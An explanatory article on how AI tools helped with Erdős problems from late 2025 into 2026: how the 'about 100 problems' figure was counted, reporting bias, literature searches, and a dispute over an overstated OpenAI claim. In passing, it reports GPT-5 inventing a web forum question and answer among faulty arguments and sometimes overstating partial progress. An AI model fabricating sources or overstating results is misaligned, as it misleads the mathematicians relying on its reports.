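# AI Tools and the Erdős Problems: The Results of Late 2025 and Early 2026

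## The Erdős problems, the website that lists them and the AI tools used

The Erdős problems are questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed in papers, letters and conversations. The website erdosproblems.com lists more than 1,200 of them by number, so "Problem 728" means number 728 on that site. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* (12 February 2026) reported that AI tools had helped to move about 100 of these problems from "open" to "solved" since October 2025. The figure came from a public wiki page that the mathematician Terence Tao had started. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* repeated it the next day. Semafor's headline went further than Scientific American's article, which attributed most of the help to literature search, meaning a search of published papers for a result that already answers the question.

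The figure's value as evidence about AI depends partly on how hard the problems were and partly on what was required for a problem to be labelled "open".

### Erdős and his prizes

Erdős worked mostly in number theory, the study of whole numbers, and combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging finite collections. He published more than 1,500 papers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, from August 2026, he owned almost nothing, lived out of a suitcase for years at a time, stayed with friends and sent problems to mathematicians all over the world.

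Erdős offered cash prizes for many of the problems and paid the first solver out of his own pocket. Token prizes were $10 or $25, while prizes for problems he considered hard or important could reach thousands of dollars. Since his death, the Combinatorics Foundation, which the mathematician Steve Butler administers, has paid the prizes. It pays only after a reputable journal has published the solution and the solver has documented that Erdős offered the amount.

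The prizes are a rough guide to difficulty. Erdős sometimes named different sums for the same problem, and Thomas Bloom, the University of Manchester mathematician who runs the website, shows the highest. *FrontierMath Erdős*, an August 2026 test of AI systems by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 open problems that Bloom picked as the hardest and most interesting. Many of them carry no prize, and he left out some open problems with large prizes.

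### From trifles to central questions

Some of the problems have occupied whole fields. One is the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns infinite lists of +1s and −1s. For any step length d, one can add up the entries at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on, stopping anywhere. Erdős asked whether, in every such list, the total can be made as far from zero as one wishes by choosing the step and the stopping point. In the 1950s he offered $500 for an answer. Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, proved in September 2015 that the answer is yes, drawing on an online collaboration that the American Mathematical Society credited alongside him on its blog. The number theorist Andrew Granville told Quanta Magazine (2015) that the result "should be an immediate observation" but had taken "vast amounts of deep ideas". The unit distance problem of 1946, number 90 on the website, has a similar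 standing. It asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjectured answer in May 2026.

Other questions are famous largely because they are easy to state. Semafor's example was the conjecture that, for every whole number n ≥ 2, 4/n is the sum of three fractions with numerator 1. For instance, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20.

Most of the list is much less famous than this. Erdős often posed questions in bulk. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Problem 339, which comes from a 100-page paper of 1980 by Erdős and Ronald Graham that contains many other problems and has some 700 citations. A question in such a paper might be deep, or the right specialist might be able to settle it quickly, and for decades nobody had much reason to find out which. The answer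 to Problem 1089 turned out to be in a passing remark in a 1981 paper. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that most Erdős problems are individual questions whose solutions need not have wider consequences. Bloom had earlier criticised the use of his list as a measure of AI, in part because its problems "vary hugely in difficulty, importance" and the effort that people had already put into them.

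### How Bloom built the site

Bloom works in arithmetic combinatorics, which combines Erdős's two main subjects, and he kept losing track of the status of individual problems, some of which people had solved and others simply neglected. In early 2023 he began a list for his own use, and he put it online mainly so that he could reach it from anywhere. The site started with a couple of hundred problems and used Python code that ChatGPT had written for him. In a blog post that Quanta Magazine quotes, he wondered whether modern techniques unknown to Erdős could resolve many of the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

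Bloom does not aim to include every question Erdős posed. According to the site's FAQ, a problem qualifies if Erdős put it on a standalone published list or offered money for it. Otherwise it usually has to be understandable and interesting by itself, which excludes a "can this be improved?" at the end of a long technical lemma. Some entries are other people's problems that Erdős liked and repeated. The site had 1,179 entries at the time of the two February articles, which both incorrectly gave that figure as the number of conjectures Erdős left behind. Quanta Magazine puts the number of questions he posed in the thousands.

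Wording the problems took more judgement. Where Erdős was unclear, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the question. He also rewrote statements he found verbose in the form he thought easiest to parse, and he asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed the content. An AI system given only the text of an entry has no access to these decisions. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe entries that were much too easy because of a slip, sometimes on the website and sometimes in Erdős's own paper.

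The list grew quickly from the 589 problems, 159 of them solved, that escabeche (2024) reported on 19 April 2024 in *You won't remember all my Erdős problems*, on the forum MetaFilter. By the end of August 2025 it had nearly a thousand problems, about a third of them solved, according to *A crowdsourced project to link up erdosproblems.com to the OEIS*, a post on Tao's blog. The number solved had risen by about 170 in sixteen months. But Quanta Magazine reports only 111 changes from "open" to "solved" over all of 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, or between five and six a month. At least 60 or so problems must therefore already have had known solutions when they were added, so the rise in the number solved is a poor measure of how fast people were solving problems. Some of the 111 also had solutions that were years old and had only just come to light.

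In August 2025 colleagues suggested that Bloom let visitors comment on the problems, and he soon added the feature with more code from ChatGPT. Readers could post references, partial results or objections under each problem, and others could reply. In October Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and once came close to finishing a master's degree in mathematics, left the first comment on Problem 1102, which concerns square-free numbers (those with no repeated prime factor). In early November he posted some progress, made without AI. Tao thought he had found a flaw in it, but after a quick exchange of comments he agreed with van Doorn. Exchanges like this gave the site a form of informal refereeing that anyone could join, and the same threads soon received proofs that AI systems had written.

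### What "open" means

On erdosproblems.com, "open" means that Bloom does not know of a solution, whereas mathematicians usually use the word for a problem nobody has solved. He warns visitors that a problem listed as "unsolved" may already have been solved, and tells them to search the literature before putting much effort into it.

Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University and Mark Sellke of OpenAI, who wrote the chapters on Erdős problems in the volume by Bubeck and colleagues, define an "open" problem roughly as one for which at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it. Published solutions can be hard to find. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on Problem 490 and mentioned it to other students as a beautiful problem, and he only later found a 1976 paper that solves it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P.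 Erdős", does not identify the problem.

Whether a problem counts as solved can also be unclear. The database behind the site marks some open problems as "falsifiable", because a finite counterexample would refute them, and others as "verifiable", because a finite example would prove them. It marks a problem as "decidable" if mathematicians have reduced it to a finite calculation, even one far too long for any computer. Huschenbeth (2026), in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, a discussion among people who formalize conjectures, asked which of these labels should count as open. Bloom answered that others can now update the detailed status, but he still sets the colour of each entry by hand, green for solved and red for open. He added that for many problems it is "somewhat of a matter of taste" when they count as solved, such as a statement proved for all large integers, where only a finite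 computation remains.

Huschenbeth counted 685 open problems on 2 February 2026, excluding about eight decidable ones. Sawhney and Sellke had reported the same number for 31 October 2025. The list grew from 1,105 to 1,179 entries between those dates, so newly added open problems roughly replaced those that were no longer open. Later in 2026, problems were solved faster than new ones were added. Feng and colleagues reported 483 solved problems in January 2026. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a page that charts the database, shows 576 solved out of 1,221 on 17 October 2026.

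### The AI tools

Much of the work between October and February used large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by generating text piece by piece. The models of late 2025 could also search the web and reason at length before answering. Their output is ordinary mathematical prose, which may be wrong, so somebody has to check it.

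OpenAI released the GPT-5 model in ChatGPT in August 2025. Its "Pro" version spends longer on each question, and in one example in Bubeck and colleagues it reasoned for more than 17 minutes before replying. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-5.2 Pro, in December. Gemini Deep Think is the corresponding slow-reasoning mode of Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind built a research agent, Aletheia, on top of Deep Think, adding a step that checks candidate solutions in ordinary language and rejects those that look wrong.

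Aristotle, from the startup Harmonic, writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. So does Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems by trial and error, with the Lean checker confirming each success. AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, instead uses an LLM to write short programs. An automatic scorer ranks what they produce, and the best programs are used as material for the next round. Bubeck and colleagues observe that this method suits search problems with a well-defined quantity to improve, such as finding an arrangement of points that beats the best one known, whereas GPT-5 accepts any kind of question.

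Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements together with their proofs. Here is a complete example: `theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`. The part before `:=` states that a + b equals b + a for any two natural numbers, and the part after it is the proof, which cites a fact from Lean's library. A small program at the core of Lean, the kernel, checks that the proof establishes the statement. If the plus signs in the statement were changed to minus signs, the kernel would reject the line. *Accelerating mathematics*, a post from the Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean among mathematicians, explains that Lean is attractive for AI-written proofs because if the code compiles, the argument is complete and correct, however clumsy. (This assumes that the author has not used `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.) The main practical limit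 is the library, which still lacks hundreds of the definitions that modern mathematics uses, and only a tiny proportion of the research literature exists in Lean. This affects many Erdős problems less than most research, because they can be stated using only whole numbers and finite sets. The kernel also cannot check whether the statement in the file is the question that Erdős meant to ask.

### Timeline, October 2025 to February 2026

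Most of these dates come from Quanta Magazine, Scientific American and Feng and colleagues.

- **October 2025:** Sawhney uses ChatGPT to find a published solution to Problem 339. He and Sellke extend the search, and OpenAI announces ten finds.
- **20 November:** Bubeck and colleagues publish their case studies with GPT-5.
- **30 November:** Bloom and Lean users discuss Aristotle's proof for Problem 124.
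- **2–9 December:** Google DeepMind runs Aletheia on the 700 problems then open.
- **25 December:** Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posts a GPT-5.2 Pro proof for Problem 333.
- **4 January 2026:** Barreto and his friend Liam Price have a GPT-5.2 Pro solution to Problem 728.
- **29 January:** Feng and colleagues release the results of the December run.
- **12 February:** Scientific American publishes the figure of about 100 problems, and Semafor follows on the 13th.

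## How the figure of about 100 problems was counted

### From a wiki to a headline

The figure comes from Tao's wiki, a page on the code-sharing site GitHub where he and other volunteers record what AI tools have contributed to Erdős problems. Scientific American wrote that AI tools "have helped transfer about 100 Erdős problems into the 'solved' column". This wording includes cases where a tool found a forgotten paper and only the problem's label on a website changed. Semafor wrote the next day that AI tools "helped solve around 100 extant problems", and described the early ChatGPT searches as finding existing solutions to "similar problems". But the searches had found solutions to the listed problems themselves, which is why Bloom could relabel them.

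Semafor's figure of 1,179 conjectures includes solved problems, which already numbered 483 in late January 2026, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that AI had solved about 100 of 1,179 unsolved problems. The Rényi Institute (2026), a mathematics research institute in Budapest, had made a similar mistake on 23 January, when its news page referred to "more than 1,000 unsolved problems". Roughly 700 problems were open at any one time that winter. If the figure of 100 were right, it would be about one in seven of those and one in twelve of the whole list.

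Readers cannot reproduce the figure from the Scientific American article. It linked to the live wiki, which volunteers kept editing, and did not state which of the wiki's categories it had added together or whether it counted partial results. Readers can still look at what the wiki recorded, and then compare the figure with a separate record of when problems changed status.

### What the wiki records

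The wiki sorts its entries by what the AI did, how much people contributed, and whether comparable work was already published. It also marks each outcome as full, partial or failed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems for mathematics, gives the fullest dated count. That count covers entries up to 30 June 2026, after which the volunteers stopped updating the page.

| What the AI did | Problems listed |
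|---|---|
| Worked largely alone; no comparable published work found | 57 |
| Worked largely alone; comparable published work found afterwards | 24 |
| Worked largely alone; comparable published work known beforehand | 37 |
| Worked with people who contributed significantly | 116 |
| Searched the literature | 77 |
| Formalized a statement's proof or another result | 184 |
| Rewrote an argument | 9 |
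| Did a computation | 3 |

The 57 problems in the top row are the closest the table comes to a list of new AI solutions, but some of those entries are partial or wrong. The row of 24 lists rediscoveries, where an AI produced an argument and someone later found comparable published work. Entries can move quickly between these two rows. In January, Tao listed a GPT-5.2 Pro proof of Problem 281 as a new solution, then moved it when a reader traced the result to a 1936 paper. The row of 37 covers problems where people knew of the published work before the AI produced its argument, so it includes new proofs of old results.

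The wiki sets no threshold for a "significant" human contribution, so whoever edits the page decides. This matters for the totals because the row for collaboration is twice as long as the row for new work by AI alone. A person who suggests a lemma, rejects two bad drafts and repairs a third has clearly collaborated, but it is harder to classify someone who only told the model to try again.

The eight rows add up to 507, which is more than the number of problems solved. *Erdős problems in the AI era* reports that, between October 2025 and June 2026, the site's database recorded only 140 occasions on which an existing problem was newly marked as solved, by people or by AI. Much of the difference comes from problems that qualify for more than one row. For Problem 728, GPT-5.2 Pro supplied a solution, Aristotle turned it into Lean, and ChatGPT then wrote up the formalized result, so the problem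 could appear under new solutions, formalizations and rewriting. The survey removed repeats within each row, which reduced the collaboration row from 132 entries to 116 problems, but it did not remove repeats between rows.

Other entries never changed a problem's status. Bubeck and colleagues report that when Sawhney and Sellke used GPT-5 to search the literature in October, they found full published solutions to some problems and partial progress on ten others. Partial progress improves a problem's page but doesn't solve the problem. A formalization may also be of a proof that mathematicians accepted decades ago. The share of solved problems with a solution formalized in Lean rose from under 1% in about September 2025 to 54% in October 2026, so any count that includes formalizations can grow quickly even when nobody solves a new problem.

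### How much the total depends on what goes in

A rough count of the wiki from around 8 January 2026, which counts repeated problems more than once, gives one full AI solution to a problem then thought open, three full rediscoveries and 19 literature searches that found a complete published answer, for a total of 23. Adding the 32 formalizations brings the total to 55. Neither total includes collaborations between people and AI. Someone writing in the second week of January could therefore have reported, with some basis, that AI had solved one open problem, helped to settle 23, or contributed to 55.

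Counts of original solutions also varied in the weeks that followed. The Rényi Institute reported that, as of 21 January, the wiki credited versions of GPT-5.2 with complete solutions to five problems. For two of these, Problems 205 and 652, no earlier solution had been found in print. About a week later, Feng and colleagues counted results from all AI systems and listed eight full solutions found autonomously, meaning that the AI supplied the mathematical ideas. They listed three more problems on which AI had settled one part of a longer question. On 12 February, Scientific American wrote of "at least two" cases in which an LLM had produced an original and valid proof with little human input.

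These counts conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different things. The Rényi Institute wrote only about ChatGPT, whereas Feng and colleagues also counted Aletheia's work. Scientific American seems to have required more originality than either, and it gave only a minimum. But Feng and colleagues' list of eight includes Problem 281, although they describe that result elsewhere in the paper as redundant with earlier literature. The team was careful and had only a few dozen cases, but it still had trouble keeping its categories consistent while the facts were changing.

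### Comparing the figure with the site's own records

The database behind erdosproblems.com can be used to check the figure without relying on the wiki's categories. *Erdős problems in the AI era* compares saved copies of the database and separates existing problems whose status changed to solved from problems that Bloom added with a solution.

| Month | Existing problems marked solved | Added already solved | Reversed or removed | Net change in solved total |
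|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 28 | 7 | 3 | +32 |
| November 2025 | 3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| December 2025 | 21 | 9 | 3 | +27 |
| January 2026 | 28 | 8 | 1 | +35 |
| February 2026 | 8 | 0 | 0 | +8 |

From October to January, 80 existing problems went from unsolved to solved. Including all of February, even the days after the article appeared on the 12th, brings the total to only 88. This total covers every cause, including proofs people found without AI and old papers they found by ordinary searching. It also counts a problem twice if someone marked it solved, withdrew the mark and later restored it.

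Taken literally, the claim that AI tools had helped to move about 100 problems into the solved column was probably an overestimate. Fewer than 90 problems appear to have made that move, with or without AI. The net increase up to the end of January was 97, but it includes 24 problems that were never "open" on the site, because Bloom listed them with their solutions. A count of about 100 is easier to explain if it included some formalizations, partial results or newly added problems. It might also be a number in the eighties, generously rounded up, though AI would then have to have helped with almost every change.

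Comparing these results with the period before October shows roughly how much changed. At the pace Quanta Magazine reports for the twenty months to August 2025, four months would have produced about 22 newly solved problems. The database shows 80, or 58 more.

Not all 58 can be credited to AI. Bloom had just opened the site to comments, and OpenAI's announcement in October brought what Feng and colleagues call a sharp increase in attention to the database. More people were therefore reading the problems, with and without AI. The figure could also be too low, since AI may have helped with some of the 22 problems that people would have settled anyway. Still, a jump from five or six a month to twenty is too large for bookkeeping to explain, and the dates fit what is known about the tools. The first literature finds came in October. Changes fell to three in November, below the old average, and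 rose again in December, when GPT-5.2 Pro came out.

Over a longer period the solved total has risen steadily, although the number of problems on the site has risen too:

| Date | Problems listed | Shown as solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 38% |
| Late January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 41% |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 46% |

These totals are about a dozen higher than those *Erdős problems in the AI era* would give for the same dates. The likely reason is a small group of problems that mathematicians have shown to be impossible to prove, impossible to disprove, or both, from the standard axioms of set theory. Huschenbeth noted that the site colours these problems green, as solved, while the page that charts the database counts them as unresolved.

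The pace slowed after the February articles. From February to September 2026 the database recorded 91 existing problems newly marked as solved, or between eleven and twelve a month. That was about twice the rate before October 2025 and a little over half the rate between October and January, even though the models kept improving. The early months may have been faster partly because they included a backlog of published solutions that nobody had connected with their problems. After several teams had searched the whole list, there were fewer of these left to find. The rate also varied widely from month to month, with 22 changes in April and three in June, so a trend based on four or five months is not very reliable.

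### Failures that nobody reports

The wiki doesn't give the number of attempts, which is its largest gap as evidence about the tools' ability. It marks some results as failed, but an entry normally exists because somebody thought there was something to show. People who give a problem to a chatbot and find nothing useful in the output usually don't report it.

In a post of 17 January, Tao (2026) described the underreporting of failures as one of the biggest statistical biases in judging how often AI tools succeed. A person or company that makes no progress on an open problem has little reason to report it, and if they do, the news is less likely to spread on social media than a success would be. The results that reach the public are therefore heavily skewed towards positive ones.

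The effect can be large. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and 100 people each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The success goes on the wiki as a problem solved by AI, and the other attempts, perhaps all 99, leave no trace. A reader who sees only the entry cannot tell this model from one that solves the problem every time. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but the bias is in the same direction.

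Tao wrote the post to recommend *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a website where Mehmet Mars Seven publishes both failed and successful attempts. The site follows an idea of the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili, and most of the attempts it documents used GPT-5.2 Pro. Tao estimated from its results that the true success rate on Erdős problems was one or two percent. About 700 problems were open, so one pass through the list at that rate would yield about seven to fourteen solutions. Tao thought this an impressively large set of contributions, but said that they were overwhelmingly at the easy end and did not yet suggest that the median Erdős problem was within reach.

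The estimate also helps explain why literature search accounted for most of the about 100 problems. A single pass by one model could not have produced nearly that many new proofs, but searching for an existing paper is a different task with a different chance of success.

Feng and colleagues published a full breakdown of their failures, and they credit Tao with advising them to present it prominently. They argue that people who claim AI is accelerating science usually present only the cases where it saved time. Such claims seldom include the hours mathematicians spend checking wrong proofs, tracking down subtle errors and searching for an unacknowledged source. Few others followed their example. When Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath Erdős in August 2026, it still described the methods behind AI solutions to Erdős problems as opaque, and asked how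 many people had tried and on which problems. One purpose of the new test was to make such attempts repeatable.

### The wiki's other warnings

The first of the wiki's caveats is that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, from a core of extremely hard questions to a "long tail" that few people have explored. Without an expert literature review, it is hard to know in advance where a given problem belongs. The wiki's rule of thumb is that a problem may well belong to the long tail if Erdős stated it only once and hardly anyone followed it up.

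The label "open" is provisional, and so is any claim to have solved an open problem first, because somebody may later find an older solution. Feng and colleagues at one stage believed that Aletheia had solved nine problems for the first time, but after they searched the literature more thoroughly and consulted outside experts, five remained. Most corrections of this kind lower the count of original AI solutions, so a figure taken soon after a burst of announcements will tend to be too high. Finding an older solution may not change the site's solved total, because the problem is solved either way and only the credit changes.

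Some entries misstate the problem Erdős meant to pose. The database still flagged 11 problems as ambiguous in October 2026, and Sawhney and Sellke's work with GPT-5 led to the correction of a misprint in Problem 1041. An AI system may give a correct proof for a misstated problem, and a hurried volunteer may record it as a full solution. The mistake then remains until someone rereads the original paper.

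For these reasons, Tao advises against using raw counts of solved problems to compare AI systems with each other or with people. In the total, Problem 339, for which ChatGPT found an existing reference, counts the same as the unit distance problem, which mathematicians had worked on since 1946.

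## Finding solutions that already existed in the literature

Most of the AI help with the roughly 100 problems consisted of finding published papers. This began one evening in October 2025, when Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing erdosproblems.com and came to Problem 339, which seemed to him too approachable to still be open. He told Scientific American that with earlier problems like this, he had searched Google until he found a reference. This time he gave ChatGPT a screenshot of the problem's page, and GPT-5 Pro found a paper with the solution on the first query.

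### Problem 339 and the paper that settled it

Problem 339 is about sets of whole numbers called bases. A set is a "basis of order r" if every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of at most r of its members, with repeats allowed. The square numbers are a basis of order 4, because Lagrange proved in 1770 that every positive whole number is a sum of at most four squares. Some numbers need repeats. The only way to write 7 as a sum of at most four squares is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1, whereas 30 is a sum of four different squares, 1 + 4 + 9 + 16.

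Erdős and Graham asked what happens if the sum must have exactly r members, all different. Some numbers, such as 7, can then no longer be written as such a sum. They asked whether the remaining numbers always make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers from 1 to N, for all large N. In *A proof of two Erdos' conjectures on restricted addition and further results* (2003), Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne proved that they do and also settled a companion conjecture by Erdős and Graham.

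The paper appeared in a leading journal, its title includes Erdős's name, and its abstract restates the question. But a reader who doesn't know "restricted addition", the specialists' term for adding different members of a set, has no reason to search for that phrase. The other way to find the paper was to go through the roughly 700 works that cite Erdős and Graham, and few people would do that for one problem out of many. The website's readers had discussed Problem 339 before October without finding the paper.

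### Searching the whole list

Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, who had recently taken leave from an academic post to work at OpenAI. Together they used thousands of queries to ask GPT-5 about every problem listed as open. According to Bubeck and colleagues, each prompt contained a link to a problem or a screenshot of it, and told the model to search the internet for a solution or partial progress, even though the site called the problem open. The instructions were the same for every problem and gave no hints. Software sent many of the queries in parallel, and GPT-5 filtered the answers before Sawhney and Sellke read them. They thought that anyone using the ordinary ChatGPT page would have had similar results on a single problem.

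They found published solutions to ten listed problems, including 339. The solution for Problem 883 settled the second of its two parts. Sellke's announcement also listed partial progress on eleven other problems, but the account published in November lists ten and classifies the eleventh, Problem 1041, as a corrected misprint. For Problem 827, they found a paper that corrects an error in Erdős's argument.

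About 700 problems were open, so the search settled between one and two percent of them. Sawhney and Sellke report that the references were generally accurate and easy to check. They saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely claimed to have found a correct reference, although it sometimes overstated partial progress. Sawhney and Sellke's account covers only answers that had passed an automatic filter, and one of the two worked for the company that makes GPT-5, but anyone can look up the ten papers.

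Other people soon did the same on a smaller scale. *The Erdős Gap* (Kowal, 2025) gives the example of Problem 94, which the site marked as solved on 5 December after a user, Boris Alexeev, posted references that ChatGPT had found. The solution was in a 1995 paper by Lefmann and Thiele. According to Kowal, Tao credited AI tools with helping to find existing solutions to almost a dozen of the problems newly marked as solved in October. Kowal counts 23 problems marked as solved that month, and saved copies of the database show a few more, so these finds made up at most about half of the total.

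### Why earlier searches had missed the papers

A mathematician looking for a known result usually follows references or tries to guess the author's wording. The ten finds include papers that neither method would have located.

Problem 1043 is one of 16 problems in a 1958 paper that Erdős wrote with two co-authors. It concerns the region of the complex plane where |f(z)| is at most 1, for a polynomial f whose leading coefficient is 1. For f(z) = z, this region is a disc of radius 1, and its shadow on any straight line has length 2. Erdős and his co-authors asked whether, for every such polynomial, the region's shadow has length 2 or less on at least one line. Christian Pommerenke showed in 1961 that the answer is no. Starting from a five-armed star, he obtained a region whose shadow is longer than 2.386 on every line.

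Pommerenke solved several of the 1958 problems in his paper and presented most of the solutions prominently, but the answer to 1043 appears in a brief comment between two theorems. Even the reviewer who summarised the paper for MathSciNet, the main database of mathematical reviews, overlooked it. Most of the work behind the comment is in an earlier article that Pommerenke published in German in 1959. GPT-5 translated and explained the proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

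The solution to Problem 515 was hard to find because it was stated in different terms. Erdős asked about entire functions, which are functions of a complex variable that are smooth everywhere, such as polynomials and the exponential. He wanted to know whether, for every entire function f that is not a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |f(z)|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ. A 1984 paper proves a more general result about integrals of e^(−F), where F is "subharmonic", meaning that its value at the centre of any circle is no larger than its average around the circle. If f is entire, then F = λ log|f| is subharmonic and e^(−F) equals |f|^(−λ), so the result answers Erdős's question. The paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem, and a search for the integral in his notation would probably not have found it.

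Wherever f is zero, log|f| is minus infinity, and the 1984 result applies only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows this. Sawhney and Sellke had to read the paper closely to check, and GPT-5 pointed them to the passages that settle the matter. GPT-5 later found a 256-page survey that mentions, on page 27, the link to Erdős's problem.

Sometimes the published result also needed a further step. For Problem 750, which concerns graphs (networks of points joined by lines), the search produced only a partial result. A 1982 paper constructs graphs in which any m points include at least (1 − ε)m that split into two groups, with no lines inside either group. Erdős had asked about a single such group. The larger of the two groups contains at least half of those points, so at least (1/2 − ε)m, which is the number in the partial version of the problem. GPT-5 supplied this easy step without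 being asked, which an older type of search engine could not have done.

An LLM with web access can start from the full statement of a problem, so nobody has to guess the right search phrase. It runs several searches, reads the papers it finds, compares their theorems with the problem, and searches again using new terms from those papers. It can also restate the problem in another field's terms before searching, because its training text includes many names for the same idea. Searching by problem number did not help in October, because Bloom's numbering is only a few years old and does not appear in the older papers.

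Another case study in the same volume tested this ability to translate on a new theorem. In a paper not yet public, Nikita Zhivotovskiy and his co-authors had proved a result about what they called "ratio covers", small sets of points that approximate a larger set up to a constant factor. Given the statement and asked for similar results, GPT-5 reasoned for about eight minutes and identified essentially the same concept in the study of decisions with several competing goals, where it is called an approximate Pareto set. The paper it highlighted, from 2000, looked unrelated at first and could have been mistaken for an invented reference. The connection was correct and led Zhivotovskiy and his co-authors to extend their theorem.

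### The October dispute over "solved"

Sellke announced the results on X. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that he described the ten problems as "listed as open", and that an earlier post in the same thread had made it clearer that the work was a literature search. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then credited GPT-5 with partial results on 11 problems and wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", adding, "They have all been open for decades." The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers echoed the claim. It also criticised Sébastien Bubeck, the first author of the November volume, for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" when he knew what the model had contributed.

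Bloom replied on 17 October that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He wrote that "GPT-5 found references, which solved these problems, that I personally was unaware of", and reminded readers what "open" means on his site. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil deleted his post, and according to The Decoder the researchers admitted their mistake.

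"Found solutions" was accurate in the sense that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. "Previously unsolved" and "open for decades" were false, because Problem 339 had been settled for 22 years and Problem 1043 for 64. A reader unfamiliar with Bloom's labels would have concluded that GPT-5 had produced ten new proofs.

Some of the criticism was inaccurate too. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, compared its work to copying someone else's homework. But GPT-5 had returned references naming the people who did the work, and Weil's description of the results left out that credit.

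OpenAI's later wording was more careful. The November volume refers to "previously published solutions" to problems that the site had not marked as known. On its own website, OpenAI listed "conceptual literature search" among GPT-5's emerging abilities and wrote that the model "does not run projects or solve scientific problems autonomously".

Bloom never disputed that the searches were useful, and in a second post he called GPT-5's literature searching "already useful and impressive enough" and a valuable addition to his site. Mathematicians lose time on questions that somebody has already answered, as Sawhney did with Problem 490 when he was a graduate student. Adding a reference to the problem's page spares others that effort. According to The Decoder, Tao regarded such work as AI's most immediate use in mathematics, ahead of attempts on the hardest open problems. François Charton, who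 works on AI for mathematics at the start-up AxiomMath, told Physics World in 2026 that LLMs "have proven their worth at literature search".

Recognising that a theorem about subharmonic functions answers a question about entire functions, as in one of the October finds, takes some understanding of both. Andrew Sutherland objected to the phrase "just a search engine" because an LLM had once or twice pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on. But other people had already come up with the main idea in each of the ten solutions, so the finds are not evidence that GPT-5 could have come up with those ideas itself.

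### Searches that missed an existing solution

The table of literature searches on Tao's wiki also includes failures. For Problems 434, 707 and 333, AI searches missed solutions that were already in print.

Problem 707 shows how hard some of these solutions are to find. It concerns Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same difference. A perfect difference set is a Sidon set whose differences, modulo some number n, give every nonzero remainder exactly once. For example, {0, 1, 3} is a perfect difference set modulo 7, because the differences between its members give each of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 exactly once. Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set can be extended to a perfect difference set. Feng and colleagues note that an offhand example in a 1947 paper by Marshall Hall disproves this, and that AI played no part in finding it. Hall published the example decades before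 Erdős posed the problem, so someone who looked only at later papers citing Erdős would have missed it.

Different systems could also produce different results for the same problem. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto posted a GPT-5.2 Pro proof for Problem 333. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem that an LLM had solved autonomously and people had not. Within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had resolved the question. Google DeepMind's Aletheia had already found a published solution in its December run, but the team had not yet released its results. Quanta Magazine reports that Barreto acknowledged the mistake, said he had now "fallen for this twice", and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature search.

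Later finds also give a rough idea of how much the October search missed. Sawhney and Sellke asked about every problem then listed as open. Problem 94 was still open in December, when ChatGPT found the 1995 paper. So were Problems 333, 591, 705 and 992, for which Aletheia located published solutions. All five numbers were on the site by October, so the search either failed to find those papers or found them and lost them in the automatic filter. Together with the ten successes, that makes at least fifteen published solutions, of which the search caught ten. Its success rate on problems with a solution in print was therefore at most about two-thirds, and it was lower if other solutions remained undiscovered. (In a few cases, such as the 1981 remark that answers Problem 1089, the published solution came to light only after an AI had produced its own.)

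A model may also reproduce a published argument without identifying its source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe such a case in the November volume. They asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. It first gave several faulty arguments, one of which included an invented web forum question and answer. Eventually it produced an elegant and correct proof of half the result. They worked out the other half themselves, then learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had posted the whole result nearly three years earlier, with the same proof that GPT-5 had given. When they asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh session what it knew about the question, it named Alon's paper. It may have done so because they asked for information rather than an answer, although the stronger model may also have helped.

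### What a search that finds nothing can show

In October, GPT-5 found ten solutions and ten partial results in the literature, but for well over 600 other open problems it turned up no reference worth adding to the site. Bloom, Tao and others soon began posting such null results in the discussion threads, including those for Problems 689 and 990. Sawhney and Sellke call a null result a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in the published literature.

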